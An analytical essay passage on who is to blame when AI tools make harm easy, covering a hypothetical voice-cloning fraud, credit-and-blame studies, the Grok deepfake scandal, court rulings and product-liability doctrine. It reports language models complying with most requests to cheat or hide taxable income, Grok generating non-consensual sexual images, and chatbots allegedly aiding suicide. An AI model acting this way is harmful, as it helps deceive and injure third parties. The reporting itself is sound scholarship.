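Clara has committed 20 frauds and attempted 1,980 more. She chose the number of calls and knew that each would go to a real family, and many of the families who didn't pay were frightened too. She might say that she made one decision and so did one wrong, but someone who poisons a reservoir also makes only one decision, and nobody counts the victims as one. Clara's distance from the families may explain why she felt little, but she set up that distance herself.

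When people are careless instead of malicious, scale matters because it raises the care they should take. A driver who looks at his phone is no more distracted than a pedestrian who does the same, but we blame the driver more because he knows that a car can kill. Likewise, people who know that their tool can reach thousands should take more care with it. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, warn that language models can automate the production of fake articles and opinion pieces. A man who once repeated a false rumour to six people in a pub can now turn it into hundreds of plausible articles without checking it. He may be no more careless about the truth than before, but his carelessness is worse when so many people may believe him.

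None of this makes Clara more to blame for a single call. She could have rung fifty families but rang one, and we don't blame people for frauds they could have committed but didn't. A legislature might still set a heavier penalty for using AI in a case like hers, as a deterrent.

### Easy decisions and easy acts

Onlookers may also judge Clara more harshly because she was quick. Participants in a study by Critcher and colleagues thought worse of a man who decided quickly to keep a lost wallet than of one who agonised first. The researchers had to address an earlier experiment by Philip Tetlock and others that pointed the other way. In that experiment, a hospital director had to choose between a sick child's expensive transplant and new equipment for the hospital, and participants judged him more harshly if he deliberated for a long time, whatever he chose.

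Critcher and colleagues repeated the experiment with 181 students, using the same wording for the version where the director lets the child die, and found the reverse. On a nine-point scale of how far they would punish or shun him, students gave the director 4.15 when he decided quickly and 3.39 when he decided slowly. In a further version, participants compared two directors and again thought worse of the one who quickly let the child die.

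The wording matters for Clara's case. In the quick version, the director "sees his decision as an easy one". The students condemned a man who found it easy to *decide* to let a child die, whereas Clara's fraud was easy to *carry out*. That difference is harder to see with a quick tool. Petra must have decided before her weeks of practice began, so her decision is clearly separate from the practice. Clara could have decided and prepared within the same five minutes, so an observer may mistake the speed of the app for the speed of her decision.

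Critcher and colleagues also have to explain why earlier research by Caton Roberts and others found that people judge criminals more harshly when they plan more. If quick decisions look worse, we might expect planning to look better. They answer that planning is often a sign that the defendant was sane and reasoning clearly, and that people attribute a lack of planning to bad character when no outside cause, such as insanity or extreme pressure, explains it. Clara wasn't insane or under pressure, but the app left her little to prepare, which is an innocent explanation for her lack of planning. Critcher and colleagues also note that a person may decide quickly because she doesn't understand what the decision involves, which wasn't true of Clara.

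### Losing the credit and keeping the blame

Someone who uses AI to write a good essay usually gets less praise for it than someone who wrote it unaided. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that effort doesn't matter equally to blame. A person must have put in some effort, shown some talent or made some sacrifice to deserve credit for a good result, but recklessness or negligence is enough to deserve blame for a bad one. On their view, using AI makes it harder for Clara to earn credit but no harder for her to deserve blame.

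Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested this idea on 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who quickly skims a blog post and then publishes it. Robin either wrote the post by hand with information from the internet, generated it with a standard AI model, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table shows how ratings for using the standard model differed from ratings for writing by hand. It leaves out Singapore, where a programming error spoiled the data on writing by hand.

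| | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 points lower | 11.4 points higher |
| United States | 24.7 points lower | 5.5 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| China | 11.8 points lower | 3.1 points lower (not statistically significant) |

Robin lost credit by using the standard model in all three countries, and Robin's blame didn't fall by a statistically significant amount in any of them. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI, which Earp and colleagues had not predicted and could not explain from their data. The model trained on Robin's own writing didn't reduce blame in any country either, but it brought credit back to a level that Earp and colleagues couldn't distinguish from the credit for writing by hand, apparently because people saw the result as drawing on Robin's earlier work.

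Robin was careless, whereas Clara meant to do harm. If a careless person can't plead that AI did the work, a deliberate fraudster has even less chance, so in one way the finding is more useful against Clara. But the argument from recklessness shows only that someone *can* deserve blame without effort. Extra effort may still add to blame, and the experiments on effortful wrongs suggest that most people think it does.

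The asymmetry is also less strange than it looks, because credit for an essay is mostly credit for skill, while blame for a fraud concerns how someone treated another person. People can often deserve moral praise without effort, too. Hartford observes that a friend who is eager to come to a recital may deserve more praise than one who has to force himself to go.

Research on AI that gives advice also suggests that people share credit with it more readily than blame. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame* describes experiments about drivers with smart assistants. Participants insisted that the assistants were only tools but held them partly responsible for the outcome of the drive, more so when it went well than when it went badly. They did not share responsibility in this way with a warning instrument that had no AI.

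People don't always leave all the blame with the human. In the third study of *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), blaming either the person or the machine reduced the blame participants gave to the other. The paper's studies concerned machines that people see as acting on their own and that had themselves broken a norm. Those machines are very different from a voice-cloning app that reads out the words Clara typed.

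## The case that blame belongs with those who made misuse easy

The people who designed Clara's app, not Clara, decided that copying someone's voice should take five minutes and that ticking a box was enough to show she had permission. Many critics of the AI industry think decisions like these deserve more blame than they get.

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that the burden should stay with companies "creating tools that are so easily misused". They say public attention is limited, so arguments about users' morals crowd out arguments about law and product design, much as arguments about personal lifestyles have distracted from climate policy. They don't want to excuse people who misuse AI. One of the people they criticize is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told a US Senate hearing in 2025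 that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom with AI and "trust them to be responsible with the tool".

Their examples are mostly about energy use, cheating and companion apps, where the user is thoughtless or vulnerable and doesn't mean to hurt anyone. Clara meant to hurt someone, so to blame the maker of her app, critics need reasons that still hold when the user intends harm.

### What makers control and what they know

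Clara chose to lie about having permission, but the tool maker controlled whether the lie would work. It could have asked for a recording of the daughter reading a random sentence, which would have taken an honest customer a minute and would probably have stopped Clara.

Nobody at the company could have predicted that Clara would rob this particular father, but it could have expected that some users would do such things, much as an insurer expects some houses to burn down without knowing which ones. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025. If only one in 10,000 of them wanted to do something cruel with it, that would be about 8,350 people every month.

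Critics also point out that makers profit from misuse, since a fraudster pays the same subscription as an honest customer. That profit is mainly a reason to suspect that a company left a gap open on purpose. It matters less in itself, because the telephone company also earned money from Clara's call.

The cost of preventing misuse matters much more. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*:

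*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an image app's managers expect users to make fake sexual images of 100 real people in a year, and each victim suffers $20,000 in harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year. A filter that would prevent nearly all of it costs $200,000 a year, counting the annoyance to honest customers whose beach photos it rejects. By Hand's test, the company is negligent if it doesn't use the filter.

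These figures also limit how much the managers could have cared. In the earlier model, *w* was the weight a wrongdoer gives to other people's suffering. Managers who know the figures and still refuse the filter must care more about $200,000 than about *w* × $2 million, so their *w* is below 0.1, compared with a limit of 0.2 for Petra. Few companies have such clear figures. Managers who never looked at the risk are careless, which is usually a lesser fault than knowingly going ahead, though it isn't much of an excuse if they could easily have looked.

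Hugh's mimic is still more to blame for the father's loss than Clara's tool maker, because he knew which family he was helping to rob and could have saved them by refusing. The difference in blame shrinks if the tool maker receives complaints about a particular account or feature and does nothing.

### The Grok scandal and the pen

The view that users alone are responsible was most prominently expressed in January 2026. On or around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that people on X, the social network he owns, could use Grok to edit images posted there. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), X offered the option "Edit image with Grok" for any picture users came across. Users could also send requests to Grok's account on X, and many asked it to undress people, including children.

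The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. Some 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Another group, AI Forensics, studied images from 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported that the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

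Soap Central's *“We’re not kidding”: Elon Musk warns against creation of illegal content* quotes an X user who defended Grok by comparing it to a pen: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." Musk answered on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Fortune (2026) reported that X's Safety account repeated his words and said that X removes illegal material, suspends accounts and works with the police. xAI answered reporters' requests for comment with the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". The company did eventually sue a user over images of child sexual abuse made with Grok, according to The A.V. Club's *Elon Musk's xAI sues users for creating deepfake CSAM*.

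Musk's statement is right about users. A man who gets Grok to make a sexual image of a colleague is as much to blame as one who makes it with editing software. But the statement is a defence of xAI only if no one else can be to blame once the user is punished.

The comparison with a pen is weaker, because a pen leaves all the drawing to the forger, whereas Grok made the pictures and often posted them publicly in reply. A closer comparison would be a painter who will paint anyone naked from a photograph, for any customer who asks, and hang the result in his window. Unlike a pen maker, who can't change what customers write, xAI and X could change what Grok produced, and they announced a series of restrictions between 4 and 20 January.

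The philosophical argument for blaming only the user is stronger than the comparison with a pen. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré discuss a man who drops a lighted cigarette in some bracken. The fire is about to go out when a second man, acting on his own, deliberately pours petrol on it. The forest burns, and we say the second man burned it. A free, deliberate and informed act usually replaces whatever came before it as the cause of the harm, and Clara's fraud was such an act.

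But Hart and Honoré also recognised that people can be responsible for giving others an opportunity to do harm. If someone promises to lock a neighbour's house but leaves it open and a burglar gets in, the burglar caused the theft, but the neighbour can still blame the person who left the house open. A tool maker can likewise be to blame if it had a duty to make misuse harder.

Another objection is that makers held responsible for every misuse will refuse many harmless requests. A filter that rejects all nudity, for example, would frustrate medical illustrators and painters. This is a good reason to keep makers' duties narrow, but it does not justify letting a tool undress strangers in photographs without their consent.

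### What courts and regulators have decided about Grok

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. Lawyers for X and xAI agreed that Grok should not produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or any images of child sexual abuse, and said that new safeguards prevented this. But on 9 March, the day the lawyers sent a letter categorically rejecting any suggestion that the safeguards didn't work, Offlimits used Grok to make a sexualised video from a photograph of a real man. Grok did not check whether he had consented. The judge also noticed that the companies claimed it was now impossible to generate images of child sexual abuse, while arguing that nobody could guarantee 100% compliance.

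On 26 March 2026 the court ordered the companies to stop, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for each that didn't comply. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) describes the order as the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over sexual content made without consent. xAI had argued that liability lay with the users who wrote the prompts. The judge rejected this because xAI designed and controlled Grok and so was the right party to prevent the images, whether or not it was liable alongside its users.

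This ruling is about who must stop the harm, and the judge made it in interim proceedings where nobody had claimed damages. Someone can be in the best position to stop a harm without being to blame for it, like the only strong swimmer on a beach when someone is drowning. But xAI had also built the feature, so it had helped create the danger.

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, went further. According to his office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), he found on 11 June that X Corp. and xAI had broken the federal privacy law that covers businesses, because they launched the image tool without proper safeguards. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes the objection that safeguards should have come "at the outset, not after the fact". Samra, a lawyer at Gowling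 WLG, reads the decision as a warning that developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse.

Dufresne could not force the companies to act, however. He recommended that X suspend Grok until it had proper privacy safeguards. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports that the companies disputed his findings, saying they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do. xAI did agree to some of his recommendations.

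The larger cases are still open. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January and can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows that the regulator has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and has reached no finding. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok app's generation of such images because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover it.

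The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The investigation was still under way when Vergnolle published her criticisms on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that the safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

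If she is right, xAI's failure was more than an oversight. The January restrictions support her to some extent, because a company that can add filters within days of a scandal could have tried them before launch. But they don't show that good filters were easy to build, since Offlimits got past the restrictions in March.

### An unlocked turntable

American judges faced an earlier version of this problem in railroad cases. Six-year-old Henry Stout and two other boys went to play on a turntable in Nebraska, a heavy platform for turning railroad engines. The company had left it unlocked and unguarded, and its employees had seen boys playing there before. The other boys pushed it round, and it crushed Henry's foot when he tried to climb on. In *Sioux City and Pacific Railroad v. Stout* (1873), the Supreme Court upheld a jury's award of $7,500, though landowners normally owed trespassers very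 little duty of care. Lawyers call the rule that grew out of such cases attractive nuisance.

The Court narrowed it in *United Zinc v. Britt* (1922). Two brothers, aged eight and eleven, died after going into a pool in Kansas that looked clean but contained sulphuric acid. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the company wasn't liable, because the boys could not have seen the pool from anywhere they had a right to be, so it hadn't drawn them onto the land.

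Most American courts have since preferred section 339 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Section 339 drops Holmes's requirement that the danger lured the child. The table lists its five conditions, all of which must hold, and applies them to the turntable and to an AI image tool that children can use.

| A landowner is liable for injury to a trespassing child if | The turntable | An image tool open to children |
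|---|---|---|
| He knows or has reason to know that children are likely to come there | Employees had seen boys playing on it | Usually true if children have accounts or nobody checks ages |
| He should realise that the thing carries an unreasonable risk of death or serious bodily harm to them | It could crush a foot | Rarely true for the child who uses the tool |
| The children are too young to notice the danger or understand it | Henry was six | True of some eleven-year-olds and few sixteen-year-olds |
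| The thing's usefulness and the cost of removing the danger are slight compared with the risk | The company only needed a lock | True of an undressing feature, doubtful for image editing as a whole |
| He fails to take reasonable care to protect them | It had no lock | True if the tool neither checks ages nor refuses to undress people |

The tool would meet even Holmes's stricter test. X displayed its editing button beside pictures that young people were already looking at, so nobody had to search for the danger.

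Whether the fourth condition is met depends on what counts as the dangerous thing. If it is image editing in general, the tool is very useful, and shutting it down would be a heavy burden. If it is the ability to undress a person in a photograph, almost nothing would be lost by removing it, just as the railroad could have protected Henry without giving up turntables.

The analogy fails on the second condition. Boys at Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania used AI to make nude images of girls they knew. The boys came to no bodily harm, and the victims were the girls, who hadn't used the tool. Section 339 protects a child who gets hurt while trespassing, but it doesn't cover other people the child harms.

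This gap matters less than it first appears. The landowner rule is an exception for trespassing children, to whom property owners would otherwise owe very little. The girls weren't trespassing, so they don't need the exception and can rely on the ordinary duty to take care not to injure other people.

That duty can cover mischief by somebody else's child. In the English case *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street, and a boy threw a stone at the horses. They bolted, and a policeman was hurt stopping them. The van's owners had to pay him, because anyone could have expected a child to do something like that. The judges didn't need to decide that the boy was blameless. Similarly, an image tool's maker should expect some thirteen-year-olds to use it on their classmates, however much each of them is to blame.

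None of this applies to Clara, because the turntable rule depends on children's poor judgement and she is an adult who understood exactly what the app would help her do.

### Defective designs

Product liability law covers adults too. A company must generally pay when a defect in its product injures someone, and the design itself can be the defect. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. An injured person therefore usually has to describe a safer version that the company could have sold. For a voice-cloning app, that might be one that requires the voice's owner to read a sentence aloud. California courts can also find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

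Makers must allow for foreseeable misuse. People often stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even if the label says it is for sitting on. The maker doesn't have to allow for misuse it couldn't reasonably foresee, such as someone using the chair as a raft.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) applied this reasoning to Snapchat, which had a "speed filter" that let users add their current speed to a photo or video. Two teenagers and a young man died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car hit a tree at 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. The parents of two of the victims alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100. Snap argued that it was protected by section 230, a 1996 American law that prevents courts from treating online services as the publishers of what other people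 post. The federal appeals court for the western states disagreed because the parents' complaint was about the filter's design, not anything a user had published.

The appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the filter was defective, so it held only that such claims can proceed. Snap removed the filter within weeks. The decision remains a precedent for suing over an app's design, and section 230 may protect the maker of a generative tool even less, because the maker's own model produces the content.

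Chatbots also raise the question of whether software is a product. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, points out that courts have usually treated software as a service. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed a product liability claim to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that offers simulated characters. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

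Conway also allowed claims against Google as the maker of a component, and held that the defendants owed a duty of care (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Google told the ABA Journal that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model (*Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*). At that stage, Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or what part Google had played.

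The other important defence appears in *Raine v. OpenAI*. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had given him advice on methods. OpenAI answered in November that his death resulted at least partly from misuse and from unauthorised, unforeseeable use. It pointed out that its terms forbade under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

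A use can be unauthorised and still foreseeable. A company that bans self-harm in its terms has plainly foreseen that some users will ask about it. The ban might count as a warning, and Adam's conduct might reduce what OpenAI owes if a jury blames him for it, but neither makes his use unforeseeable. The 100 referrals are a better defence, because they suggest that OpenAI had tried to prevent the harm. One reply is that a safeguard is weak if it detects a danger 100 times and lets the conversation continue. OpenAI's answer is a pleading in an unresolved suit, and a jury would normally decide what the company should have foreseen.

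### When the user hurts someone else

In *Lemmon*, *Garcia* and *Raine*, the people who died had been using the product or riding with someone who was. A woman whose colleague makes a fake sexual image of her hasn't misused anything, so the tool's maker can blame him but not her. His crime came between the tool and the harm, and lawyers ask whether it was a superseding cause, one that frees everyone who acted earlier from liability.

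Section 449 of the *Restatement (Second)* sensibly provides that if the likelihood of a third person's act is what makes someone negligent, the act doesn't free him from liability, even if it is a crime. A hotel with broken locks can't escape liability because a burglar robbed its guests, since locks are meant to keep burglars out. Likewise, if the defect in an image tool is that it undresses strangers on request, its maker can hardly claim that such a request frees it from liability.

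In *Maynard v. Snapchat*, a driver who was allegedly using Snapchat's speed filter at more than 100 miles an hour hit another man's car. The Georgia Supreme Court held in 2022 that makers must take reasonable care to reduce foreseeable risks from their designs, including those that arise when someone else misuses the product on purpose.

The argument is harder to make against a general-purpose chatbot. Ayanian describes a suit, filed in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his mother and then himself. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and is also conducting a criminal investigation. Rinkerman connects the state's disputes to a mass shooting at a university and a double murder. A murder that follows a long conversation with a chatbot is tied much less closely to the tool's design than an undressed photograph is to an undressing feature. Plaintiffs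 would need to show what the chatbot contributed and what a reasonable alternative would have detected or refused.

Legislators can also decide that makers shouldn't be liable even for foreseeable crimes. In 2005, the US Congress barred most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. That law doesn't cover AI.

Several suits over sexual images now raise these questions. A class action filed in California on 23 January alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Another suit names both SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, and Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion. Huo's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that new plaintiffs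 had joined that suit by July, saying that people had used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. The claims in both suits are still allegations.

One defendant, xAI, runs Grok on its own computers and can refuse a request or close an account. The other, Stability AI, has released models that people can download and run themselves, so it can't refuse their requests. It made its choices earlier, when it decided what to train the models on and whether to release them. A safer alternative design for Stability AI would therefore have to be a different model or a different way of distributing it.

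The father in Clara's case would have trouble relying on any of this. American product liability mainly covers injury to people and damage to property, but he lost money. He might sue the tool maker for ordinary negligence, but courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who had no dealings with the defendant.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is clearer about software but changes his position little. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and judges must take account of reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse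 that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children.

A deliberate sexual fake made by an adult seems to fall outside that explanation. But the maker may still be liable if its tool is defective for another reason, such as breaking the EU's new ban on AI tools that undress people. Under article 13, a third person's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a company's liability. The maker of a defective tool would therefore owe the victim full compensation, with no deduction for the part played by the person who typed the request.

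The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, however, including death, bodily injury, medically recognised harm to psychological health, damage to property and the loss of private data. According to the preamble, financial loss or an invasion of privacy is not enough by itself. A woman who develops diagnosed depression after a colleague fakes a nude image of her could claim under the directive, but if she were only humiliated and furious, she would have to rely on privacy law instead, as Offlimits did in Amsterdam.

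### Tools promoted for misuse

Some makers do more than fail to prevent misuse. The US Supreme Court dealt with this in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a copyright case. Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away file-sharing software, which people mostly used to share music and films illegally. Two decades earlier, the Court had refused to hold Sony liable merely because customers could use its video recorders to copy films illegally, since the recorders had plenty of lawful uses.

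File-sharing software had lawful uses too, but the Court ruled unanimously against the companies. The justices held that anyone who distributes a device with the object of promoting its use for infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the resulting infringement. They cited evidence that the companies had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for illegal copying, and had not tried to develop filters. The companies also sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. The Court added that the missing filters would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

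*Grokster* is a copyright decision and doesn't govern sexual images or fraud, but the distinction is a good guide to blame. An app whose advertisements invite customers to undress any woman they know is clearly on the wrong side of it. Its makers want the misuse. Morally, they are much like Hugh's mimic, except that they don't know the victims' names.

Grok is harder to classify. xAI had promoted a "spicy" mode for sexual material, which critics see as an invitation. But sexual images of invented adults or consenting people are different from images of women who never agreed to them, and X's terms prohibited the latter. What is publicly known fits recklessness better than a wish for the misuse to happen. That assessment could change if the lawsuits bring out internal messages showing that managers expected the undressing and welcomed the attention it brought.

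Clara's tool maker might be anywhere on this scale. A company that sells voice cloning to people who record audiobooks, checks for permission and closes accounts after complaints has done little wrong, even though Clara got past its checks. A company that advertises its voices as good enough to fool your own parents is encouraging customers to use them for deception.

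## Whether ease leads people into wrongs they would not otherwise commit

The maker of Clara's tool might reply that she would have robbed somebody anyway. If, without the app, she would have practised for weeks as Petra did, then the app saved her that work and the father lost no more than he would have otherwise. But if she would have dropped the idea without it, he would still have his $10,000.

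The answer matters a great deal for judging companies. Under Learned Hand's test, a filter counts only for the harm it prevents, which is none if the people it stops get the same result elsewhere. In the image-app example, the expected harm was $2 million a year and the filter cost $200,000. Let *d* be the share of that harm that would happen anyway by some other method. The filter then prevents harm worth

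(1 − *d*) × $2 million

which is more than it costs as long as *d* is below 0.9. So the company's reply works only if at least 90% of the harm would have happened without its app. It doesn't work at all for a company that wants the misuse. Hugh's mimic couldn't excuse himself by saying that another mimic would have taken the job.

The views about users depend less on this question. Anyone who thinks ease leaves blame unchanged can accept either answer, since Clara intended the fraud either way. But if easy tools mostly attract people who would have given up at the first obstacle, it is safer to guess that a typical user is less determined than Petra, which helps the argument from lost chances. More users would also have trivial motives, like the man on the train. If the tools serve only people who had already made up their minds, Clara is as determined as Petra but has better equipment, and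 her blame depends almost entirely on her intent.

### Cheating through a machine

Some people who wouldn't cheat in person will cheat through a machine. To show this, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people to report ten die rolls they saw on a screen (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025). Participants earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two for each 2, and so on up to six. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

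The first study randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program report for them. The second group had to write the program's rules, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 2. The third chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, which was either honest, sometimes exaggerated, or all sixes. The fourth only set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, was the same except that participants could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half did, and the figures for the program cover only the other half. The results of the two studies were nearly identical.

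| How participants reported | Honest (approximate) |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By writing explicit rules for a program | 75% |
| By choosing examples for a program to learn from | 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | 15% |

People in the first study were assigned to groups at random, so those with the dial were presumably no less honest than the others. Roughly 80% of them cheated but would probably have been truthful if they had reported by hand.

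The researchers counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy as a partial cheat, and some of those people may not have thought they were lying. But the main pattern held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by what they call moral cost. People dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and the dial let them ask for a lie without saying what it was. Effort can't explain much of the pattern, because typing ten numbers is hardly work. So the vagueness of the instruction, which is not one of the four parts of ease, seems to have mattered.

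Vague instructions are common outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues mention a review-writing tool that made up specific false claims when users gave it only general guidance. Observers may also be lenient towards people who give vague instructions, as Carro and Lagnado's participants were when the AI system chose hacking by itself. An interface that accepts vague instructions may therefore lead to more wrongdoing while making each wrongdoer look less guilty.

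Clara, however, gave the app the exact words she wanted the father to hear, so she was more like the participants who wrote explicit rules. About 25% of them cheated, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves, and the researchers hadn't expected this difference. People may be a little more willing to lie through a machine, even when they have to spell out the lie.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as chatbot users do. They classified about a quarter of their own instructions as requests to cheat, and such requests were not significantly more common with machines than with human helpers. On this evidence, a chat window encourages cheating much less than a dial does.

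The human and AI helpers differed more than the people giving them orders. In the study by Köbis and colleagues, 975 people had a financial incentive to follow the instructions, yet complied with only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task, and about 60% in a task where participants could hide income from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Hugh needed a mimic who would agree to help, and he might have met several refusals even with money on offer. A tool that hardly ever refuses lets more frauds go ahead, even if no one is more willing to commit them. Adding a sentence that flatly forbade false reports to the request did more to stop the models than general reminders about honesty.

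None of these experiments compared a hard and an easy way of committing the same wrong. The stakes were a few cents, the money came from researchers, and nobody risked punishment. Moving a dial to gain 25 cents is very different from convincing a father that his daughter is in jail. The effect was also much smaller when the victim was sympathetic. In the tax study, people told machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average, and told human helpers to declare 85%. That gap could still cost a tax office a lot of money, as Köbis and colleagues note, but it doesn't suggest that AI leads otherwise honest people to steal.

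In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman tested whether people use AI to shed responsibility. They gave each participant $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT complete the transfer by telling the stranger a payment code. This made the experiment much longer, yet about 35% chose it, and they gave significantly less than the other participants. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it.

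In this case, acting selfishly took more effort with the AI than without it, and people used it anyway. They seem not to have wanted to decide alone. People whom the researchers classed as prosocial, meaning that they normally care about sharing, were significantly more likely to use the AI than selfish people were. If that holds for worse acts, machines would mainly tempt people who need to quiet their conscience, since the others don't need the help. But keeping most of a gift is not a crime, and participants chose whether to use ChatGPT, so some of them may have planned to give less from the start.

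### Motorcycles, helmets and opportunity

Criminologists have studied for much longer how small obstacles affect serious wrongs. Situational crime prevention, which Ronald Clarke and his colleagues developed at the British Home Office from the 1970s, aims to reduce crime by changing circumstances, such as by adding locks or gates, rather than by changing offenders. According to Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, critics objected that it would only displace crime. If opportunity only affects when and where determined people offend, a thief who finds one door locked will try the next.

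A road safety law in West Germany accidentally provided a good test. It phased in compulsory helmets for motorcyclists from 1976, but riders faced no penalty until police began imposing on-the-spot fines in August 1980. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, found that motorcycle thefts didn't fall before the fines began, but fell every year afterwards. A thief without a helmet would now attract attention as he rode away.

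| Year | Motorcycles stolen | Cars stolen | Bicycles stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153,153 | 64,131 | 358,865 |
| 1981 | 143,317 | 71,916 | 410,223 |
| 1982 | 134,735 | 78,543 | 453,850 |
| 1983 | 118,550 | 82,211 | 415,398 |
| 1984 | 90,008 | 72,170 | 376,946 |
| 1985 | 73,442 | 69,659 | 337,337 |
| 1986 | 54,208 | 70,245 | 301,890 |

Motorcycle thefts fell by about 99,000, or 65%. Mayhew and colleagues checked whether thieves had switched to cars or bicycles, the most likely substitutes for someone who wants a thrill or a ride home. Over the whole period, car thefts rose by only about 6,000 and bicycle thefts fell by 57,000. Some would-be motorcycle thieves may have switched to cars at first, since car thefts were 18,000 higher in 1983 than in 1980. But car thefts then dropped while motorcycle thefts kept falling, which we would not expect if thieves were stealing cars instead of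 motorcycles.

Other explanations for the fall in motorcycle theft are also weak. The number of teenagers was declining, but all other forms of theft rose by 21% between 1980 and 1986. Motorcycle registrations did not increase after 1980, so the country had not become saturated with motorcycles. In London, motorcycle thefts fell by 24% in the year after a helmet law took effect in 1973.

A professional who steals motorcycles to sell them can easily buy a helmet. Mayhew and colleagues therefore reason that the helmet law mostly stopped joyriders and people who wanted a lift home, and that these may have been the majority of thieves. The only obstacle was having to think of bringing a helmet. Voice cloning removes much larger obstacles, so it would be surprising if it had no effect on the number of frauds.

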